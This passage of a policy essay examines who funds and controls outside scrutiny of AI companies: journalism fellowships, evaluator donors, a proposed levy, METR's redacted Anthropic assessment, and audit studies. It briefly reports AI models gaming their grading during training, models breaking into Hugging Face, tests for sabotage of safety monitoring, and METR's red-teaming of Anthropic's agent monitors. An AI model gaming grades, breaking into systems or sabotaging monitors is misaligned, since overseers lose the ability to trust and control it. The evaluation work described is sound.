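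He worries much less about gifts from people who got rich from AI, because he expects there to be many such donors with different motives. He may be right, but Tarbell currently gets nearly 90% of its money from a single funder.

### The dispute over an NBC News story

In October 2025 NBC News reported on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized it. That December, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the article's author, rather than about the reporting. The author was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

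OpenAI was right about the disclosure. If a story presents an organization as the target of a company's lawyers, and that organization helped pay the reporter, readers should be told, even if its share was tiny. But the complaint was no reason to doubt the facts, and OpenAI had publicly defended the subpoenas rather than denying them.

The dispute soon widened to Tarbell's whole program. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 16 fellows of 2025, up from seven the year before. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. It also noted that NBC took on its fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs.

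This is weak evidence that donors shaped the coverage. The Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who were also writing about deepfakes, self-harm and data centers in 2025. Critics often accuse effective altruists of neglecting some of the subjects the Examiner listed, such as bigotry in AI models and data centers' energy use. The Examiner also noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which could explain much of the pattern.

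Crosson replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving also denied any involvement in coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but still advised editors to think twice about reporters whose salaries come from an organization with a point of view. His own employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

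A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but it doesn't affect whom Tarbell hires, what it teaches them for three months or which subjects it funds. In its appeal for donations on Manifund, Tarbell listed journalists' skepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years as a problem with AI coverage. It says it chooses fellows for their "understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but people disagree about what counts as understanding AI. Tarbell may well be right about the technology, but a newsroom spending its own money might have picked someone with other priorities.

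Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that covered Britain's tests of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that funders have no part in its editorial decisions. Transformer is open about holding some core views on AI, so readers can at least allow for them. Readers get less warning when a Tarbell fellow writes for a general newspaper, so the newspaper needs to print the disclosure.

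### Who pays the evaluators

Independent evaluators depend on a similarly small group of funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and, where possible, to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside groups recurred across developers, and some took money from companies they helped to evaluate. Funding for these groups was significantly more concentrated than if it had been distributed at random.

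The count gives the same weight to a quick benchmark run and a month-long investigation. A system card cites only the work its developer chose to mention, so a hobbyist's test would rarely appear. The study therefore covers the evaluators that companies recognize, which is useful but narrower than outside scrutiny as a whole. It could also trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

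*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety research since 2017 at about $336 million, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the funding it could track. Coefficient Giving has called for more funders to enter the field. It gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*, $22.7 million in October 2026.

Relying on so few donors is risky even if they never interfere. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared with it.

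### METR's donors and their ties to Anthropic

Some critics claim that evaluators' donors have a stake in the companies they evaluate. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation, through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. He concluded that METR and Tarbell both depend on Anthropic's success, and that METR is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

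METR's list of supporters doesn't support this. It includes the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and many more, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Some money from Good Ventures could still have reached METR, since the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their contributors.

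*Why donate?* repeats METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier companies. The ban replaced a looser rule. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

METR has donors with a likely interest in Anthropic, though not the ones Bass emphasized. It thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Bass's charge fits Tarbell and Epoch AI better, since both get large sums from Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz was another early investor in Anthropic.

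If a harsh report reduced the value of a foundation's $7.7 billion holding by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $385 million. If it then cut all its grants by 5 percent, an evaluator with a $5 million grant would lose $250,000, probably less than it would lose by getting caught in a whitewash. The donor therefore has much more reason than the evaluator to care about the result, and the evaluator mainly needs protection from donors. Having several donors helps, as do multi-year grants that nobody can cancel over a finding.

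Bak-Coleman thinks the appearance of a conflict of interest is damaging by itself. He borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. As an analogy, he imagines oil companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" that pays a set of evaluators. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook and doesn't run Anthropic. But I think many reasonable outsiders would trust an assessment less if its main funder owned billions of dollars of stock in the company being assessed.

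Changing the donors would not remove every tie between evaluators and AI companies, because government evaluators could also have friends at those companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) mainly complains that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and that the two organizations are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research center it works from also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with ties like these.

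### A levy on AI spending

Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be better than paying its own evaluator. In September 2026 it chose the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators within Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluators' work directly because no suitable pooled or public fund exists yet.

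Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for survival. Even $200 million a year would be well under 1 percent of its revenue. But Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a business relationship to protect.

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that leading AI companies each pay into a pooled fund 0.05 percent of what they spend on data centers, chips and other capital for general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, so no company would hire its own. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Koivula was then a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, so this idea also comes from people who worry about AI risk.

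They estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large US company pays its financial auditors. Capital spending has since grown enormously. *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together that is $740 billion, and the levy on it is:

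0.0005 × $740 billion = $370 million

This is an upper limit, because the total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and other things unrelated to general-purpose AI. If half of the total counted as general-purpose AI spending, the fund would get $185 million a year, and if a quarter did, about $93 million. Even the lowest figure is more than nine times Tarbell's whole pledge. The highest figure, for a single year, is more than Coefficient Giving has put into AI safety research since 2017.

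A levy on capital spending would have two problems, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so Microsoft, Amazon and Google would pay for machines that other companies use to train models. The fund would also shrink in a slump, when companies might be most tempted to skimp on safety. A levy on all computing spending, whether the machines are owned or rented, would fix the first problem and could reduce the second.

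Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. A voluntary fund could start quickly, but on these figures Amazon could save up to $110 million a year by leaving, and might be most eager to leave just after a bad assessment.

### Collecting and spending the money

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their systems need. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, a public body would approve its budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit it every year. They compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

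The administrator would divide the fund into five accounts:

- core verification by licensed evaluators, the IVOs;
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, checking fixes and responding to incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block;
- grants for shared methods, training and new entrants;
- public reports on the combined findings;
- administration, including security and appeals.

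IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee would check whether the plans were technically good enough before comparing costs. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a friendlier one. Payment would depend on finishing agreed stages of the work, and an IVO would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

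Kalkar and colleagues cite several precedents, none of which goes quite this far. US public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose those auditors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, yet the board relies on Meta for more money when that runs out. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and they can't choose the reviewer. However, the agency negotiates the terms of those fees with the industry every five years, which gives the companies some influence over their regulator.

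Passing the law would be the hardest part, because the companies have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and plenty of lobbyists. I still think assigned evaluators are worth fighting for, because if companies paid into a common fund but still chose their own evaluators, the evaluators would compete to please them, as they do now.

### Public budgets

Some government money already reaches outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute supports METR, which also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In October 2024, the institute also began offering researchers grants of up to £200,000 per project. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* treats grants to outside organizations as one of four ways to develop tests, alongside work by governments, their contractors and AI companies.

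A government can fund a test that no donor finds interesting and keep funding it for decades. But governments have their own interests in AI, because they buy it, compete with one another over it and try to attract the companies that build it. A ministry that has just bought a chatbot for its benefits office may not want to pay for an investigation of that chatbot.

Public money is even less comfortable for reporters, who also need to be free to criticize the government. In July 2025 Congress canceled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after President Trump accused NPR of bias. An endowment with an independent board would be safer than an annual budget, though a determined legislature could probably undo that too.

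### Money for people who work alone

Most of these schemes suit organizations better than individuals.

| Source of money | Amount | Could a lone reporter or hobbyist get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | Salary of $75,000 to $135,000 | Reporters can, if they work full-time in a partner newsroom |
| Tarbell reporting grants | $1,000 to $20,000 in the past | Yes, if they are established journalists |
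| Tarbell's new fund | Usually $50,000 to $500,000 | Only through a newsroom or media venture |
| Pulitzer Center fellowship | Up to $25,000 | Yes; four of this year's nine fellows are freelancers |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Not set | Unlikely; assessors need a track record and strong security |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Set by bids and grants | Possibly, through the grants for methods and new entrants |

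Freelance reporters have the best chance of getting a grant. Tarbell Grants' *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* offers money for stories about harms from frontier models and about AI companies' inner workings and lobbying. A grant of $10,000 could pay for a few months of part-time work and many API calls.

Hobbyists do worse, partly because of paperwork. Someone who spends two weekends testing how a chatbot answers questions about medicines won't spend another weekend on an application with a budget and references. A pseudonymous jailbreaker may be unable to apply at all. Kalkar and colleagues allow for an IVO as small as one consultant, but that person would still have to prove their expertise and document their methods.

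A levy could reach these people cheaply if designed to. One percent of $370 million would pay for 370 awards of $10,000 every year. The fund could make the awards after publication, once another tester had reproduced the result, so nobody would need to write a proposal or give a real name. It would work much like a bug bounty, except that the company wouldn't decide which findings deserved payment, and the winner could publish everything that was safe to publish. The main difficulty is that testers would still have to cover their own costs first, and some would never recover them.

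## The companies' case for controlling access and publication

Even if a pooled fund paid for every test in this field, AI companies would still decide who may use a model before release and what an evaluator who has seen confidential material may publish. They have good reasons for wanting some of that control.

### What a company risks by letting evaluators in

Evaluators may learn trade secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, list what a developer may want to hide, including a model's weights (its learned parameters), architecture, training methods and safeguards. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a company eight months ahead could spend $500 million to train a model that would cost a rival $1 billion. Even limited access may reveal parts of a model's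 design through the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

Secrecy can also have a safety benefit. When Anthropic cut evidence from an outside assessment in November 2026, it said the information "could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious concern for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, since published methods would help careless companies as much as careful ones.

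Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable because so few groups can do this work. METR, for example, spent six days inside OpenAI in July and August 2026 and began an assessment at Anthropic on 12 August. Barring individuals from working at both companies at once would be a minor restriction, but extending the ban to whole organizations would exclude the few groups able to compare the companies.

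Published findings can help attackers. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes it, and a detailed description of a safeguard can show people how to evade it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

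Poor tests can mislead the public. An evaluator may miss a dangerous skill by setting a model up badly, or start a scare by misreading a strange answer. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that there are many doubts about the state of the science. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

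A mistaken report could also be expensive. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). If a mistaken report reduced that valuation by 1 percent, shareholders would lose more than $20 billion. But an accurate report could cost them just as much, so the company has a conflict of interest in judging which reports are mistaken.

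However, these reasons justify only limited powers, not a veto over unwelcome conclusions. Trade secrets and attack details are grounds for deleting particular passages. The risk of a bad test is a reason to let the company see a draft and publish a reply, as LMArena did when researchers criticized its leaderboard.

### Hiding the test from the company

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them, either deliberately or because logged prompts end up in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a 500-question test. If 100 questions leak and the model memorizes them, it will get those 100 right along with 240 of the other 400, raising its score to 68 percent without any gain in ability.

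Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may need a version without safeguards, which the company doesn't want to hand over. The company may need the test questions to check the result, but the evaluator doesn't want to reveal them. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements mostly protect the company. In their example, the testers of OpenAI's o3 used only the "semi-private" questions from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and held back the fully secret ones.

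Unlicensed testers have even less protection, because every prompt they send to a closed model passes through its maker's computers. They also can't be sure which version they are testing, since a company could offer a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more permissive one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design, so that outsiders can tell whether two tests used the same version.

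Some technical methods would let an outside evaluator test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The company loads its encrypted model, the evaluator loads the encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. Both sides still have to trust the chipmaker. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Cryptographic methods could in principle do the same without special chips by computing directly on encrypted data, but they are still far too slow for large models.

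Hobbyists can use a much cheaper technique. A tester can run a file of questions through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publish the string before testing. Anyone who later sees the file can confirm that the tester didn't change the questions to suit the result. But this doesn't hide the questions from the company once the test begins, and no technical remedy stops a company from blocking the report by contract.

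### From the September pledges to the November redactions

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, predate the companies' public promises. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went into OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

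In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence."

On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, was to attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Stanciuc pointed out that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so the contract would settle both.

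On 13 October Reuters cited two people familiar with the private talks, who said that until at least 5 October both companies had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A third person said these negotiations are difficult because the information a company considers its most valuable property is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

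Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to Stan. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its work, because evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and sign off on new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work.

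Even a temporary right to sign off on a report is editorial control. A new firm's inexperience is a reason to correct its mistakes, but Anthropic could do that by commenting on a draft. If the rule applies to Faculty, Anthropic would both pay the evaluator and approve its reports.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on better terms. IT之家 reports that Anthropic can't veto publication and can require cuts only in certain categories. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

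The first big test of these promises came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

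METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can still examine the benchmark scores, which METR estimates are rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The public evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence METR saw. But METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions don't mean Anthropic hid something decisive.

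Amodei's promise covered key findings, and METR published those. Readers have to trust METR for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned against this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's verdict. Without a settled way to measure the danger, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can disagree about what it means.

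Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), credited Anthropic for granting access and would have accepted the cuts as a condition of it. He particularly regretted the removal of the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. That would be a sensible compromise because lawmakers could read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

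In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR's access also revealed that a longer, private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

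The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left out an important uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have worked that out. It became public because Anthropic let METR read the private version and publish its disagreement, which is a good argument for this kind of access even with heavy redactions.

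### What a sound agreement would contain

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms that would protect trade secrets without letting a company suppress a bad result. The table compares these terms with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Term | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of staff who do similar work, with a reason for any refusal | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team |
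| Duration | Continuous | Eleven weeks for the November assessment; Amodei has committed to an ongoing arrangement |
| Company's right to make cuts | Narrow, and never because a finding is unfavorable | Any non-public information in the November reports |
| Notice to readers | State whether the cuts affect the conclusions | Yes, with a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports on 5 November |

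The right to make cuts is the weakest part of METR's arrangement. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to remove non-public information has almost no limit. The categories Anthropic announced in October should narrow that right if they are specific.

Readers now get much better notice of redactions. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Such disclosure makes heavy redaction embarrassing, which may restrain a company more than a good-faith clause.

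To address disputes over security, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take offsite and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also want a named senior employee to be responsible for the company's response. Serious problems would go to the company's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government if they remained unfixed. The company could still refuse to act, but it would have to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt.

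### Models the public could not test

A company has the most control over scrutiny when it doesn't release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. They could learn a lot about Mythos, but their job was to find flaws in their software, not to report on the model to the public.

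Everyone else had to work from what the participants and Anthropic published. Using that material, Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This is a useful check on Anthropic's claims, though Epoch could only examine results that someone had chosen to release.

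On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A hobbyist could now test Fable 5's advice on medicines or its Kiswahili, but a question about hacking might go to the weaker model.

METR, the best-known independent evaluator, assessed OpenAI's restricted model GPT-5.6 Sol in June in partnership with the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them partnerships and three with no company involvement. Those three all covered open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

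Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at the end of September, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google wrote that the model hadn't sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. Outsiders without access could not rerun those tests or try different ones.

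If a model can break into important systems, letting thousands of strangers test it could cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent, so restricting access is the right decision. But the restriction also keeps outsiders from checking everything else about the model, including its bias and its medical advice, and a selected customer may start using it on people who don't know what it gets wrong. Claiming that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising, and the claim is hardest to check while access is restricted. A company could reduce both problems by letting an outside body choose some of the early testers and by including researchers who study everyday harms.

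### Embargoes, previews and refusals

Companies control reporters' access mainly through timing. Under an embargo, a reporter receives a product or document early and agrees not to publish before a set hour. This can improve the coverage, because a reviewer with a week to use a model can test it properly instead of racing to publish first. A company needs to ask for little more than this delay. OpenAI's terms for Simon Willison's preview of GPT-5 set a date but gave the company no say over the text.

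Some embargoes also restrict whom reporters can contact. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration gave selected reporters early news of its plans to regulate e-cigarettes on condition that they didn't contact outside experts until the embargo ended. The first stories therefore relied heavily on the agency's account. A similar condition on an AI preview would be worse than a short deadline, because few reporters can judge a technical claim without an expert's help.

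The choice of reviewers can shape launch-day coverage even when the terms of access are fair. If a company gives previews to 20 reviewers, readers that day will mostly see those reviewers' opinions. The company can invite people who are usually enthusiastic, so it doesn't have to influence what any of them write. Everyone else will publish days later, when fewer people are looking for a review.

Companies can also refuse to talk. In February 2020 *MIT Technology Review* published a profile of OpenAI by Karen Hao, who had spent three days in its office. She described a secretive and competitive company that didn't match its public image. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao writes that OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Shortly before the book came out, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI had cooperated with only two books about the company, both by other writers, and complained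 of people "intent on twisting things".

OpenAI was entitled to choose which interviews to give, and Hao's later work suggests that the refusal didn't stop her, because she relied on employees, former employees and documents. The refusal would do more harm to a reporter who lacked those contacts, or whose editor wanted a company response before every story. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone further in one respect by sending reporters an automatic reply that reads "Legacy Media Lies". Because friendly and hostile reporters get the same reply, it shows contempt for the press but doesn't punish anyone for a particular story.

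### Telling retaliation from caution

Proof that a company withdrew access because of what someone published is rare. The clearest example is from December 2020, when the chipmaker Nvidia told Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that reviews computer parts, that it would no longer send free graphics cards for review. Nvidia made its motive plain in the email, complaining about the channel's emphasis and offering to reconsider if its "editorial direction" changed. It apologized and reversed the decision within days, after other reviewers protested. In Hao's case, the evidence is the timing, her account and Altman's later remark, which together make retaliation likely but don't prove it. Midjourney banned Reid Southen after his tests, but he was also breaking its terms.

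Caution is easier to document, because METR has described its own. It left some unflattering claims out of its pilot report, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR doesn't report any threat. Comparisons between companies are among the most useful things an evaluator could publish, so this caution leaves readers with less useful information.

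Records of who gets access would help reveal retaliation. Suppose a company normally drops 20 percent of its early reviewers between one launch and the next, and ten of them wrote harsh reviews last time. On average, about two of those ten would be dropped. The probability of six or more being dropped by chance is less than 1 percent. The company might have another reason, such as the reviewers' small audiences, but it would owe the public an explanation. Only the companies have complete lists, though reviewers could compile a partial one by disclosing each time they receive early access or are dropped.

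Such a list would miss evaluators who soften their criticism in advance. If they all did this, the company would never have to drop anyone, and its record would look perfect. Detecting this requires seeing their drafts. An evaluator could deposit each report with a neutral third party before the company sees it, and the third party could release it after a year with any dangerous details removed. Comparing it with the published version would show what the company cut. It wouldn't show what the evaluator had decided not to write, so evaluators would also need to log the claims they left out and why. Interviews with people who have left these organizations could help check the logs.

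## Whether the source of money changes the findings

People who want pooled or public money for outside scrutiny expect examiners to go easy on a company that pays them, while people who trust the market expect fear of losing customers to keep examiners honest. The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

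Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
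3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those factories without warning the auditors.

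The auditors hired by factories had been hiding many violations. For airborne particles, they reported 7 percent of factories above the legal limit, while repeat visits showed that 59 percent were. Nearly three quarters of their readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better firms.

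Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was nearly all in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually reserved closure warnings and power cuts for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

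Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Pay for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomize that step. Repeat visits may also have helped by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate even at factories under the old system.

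The case for the other parts rests on reasoning. Factories that still chose their auditors could look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid, and a well-paid auditor could invent the numbers if nobody checked the readings. The experiment therefore supports the whole package but doesn't show that changing the payer would be enough. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposed fund, the reserve for repeat tests may matter as much as pooling the money.

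### Advertisers and the press

Reporters can favor a company by choosing what to cover, so they have less need to invent numbers. In surveys, 70 to 90 percent of US newspaper editors said advertisers had pressured them, and the great majority said they didn't give in. Studies of what publications print suggest that some publications do give in.

*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) tested whether a publication was more likely to recommend a mutual fund if the fund's manager had recently advertised there. It covered recommendations from 1997 to 2002 and controlled for the fund's past returns, fees, size and independent rating, and for the manager's advertising elsewhere.

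All three personal finance magazines in the study were more likely to recommend funds from companies that advertised with them. At *Money*, an extra $1 million in advertising raised the chance of a recommendation by 0.2 percentage points for each of the company's funds, compared with an average fund's chance of about 0.5 percent. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that eight or nine of the 100 funds on the magazine's annual list would have been different without the influence of advertising. They found no such pattern at the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Mutual funds supplied 15 to 28 percent of the magazines' advertising revenue but less than 4 percent of either newspaper's.

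The bias cost readers little money, because the favored funds later performed about as well as the ones they displaced. The magazines also showed no clear tendency to spare advertisers from criticism.

Car safety recalls are a harder test, because drivers want to hear about dangerous cars and manufacturers would rather they didn't. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* reports that between 2000 and 2014, US newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Reader demand doesn't easily explain this. This bias is also more worrying than a slightly generous list of funds, because readers can't notice an article that never appeared.

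### Bond ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds to see whether who paid made a difference.

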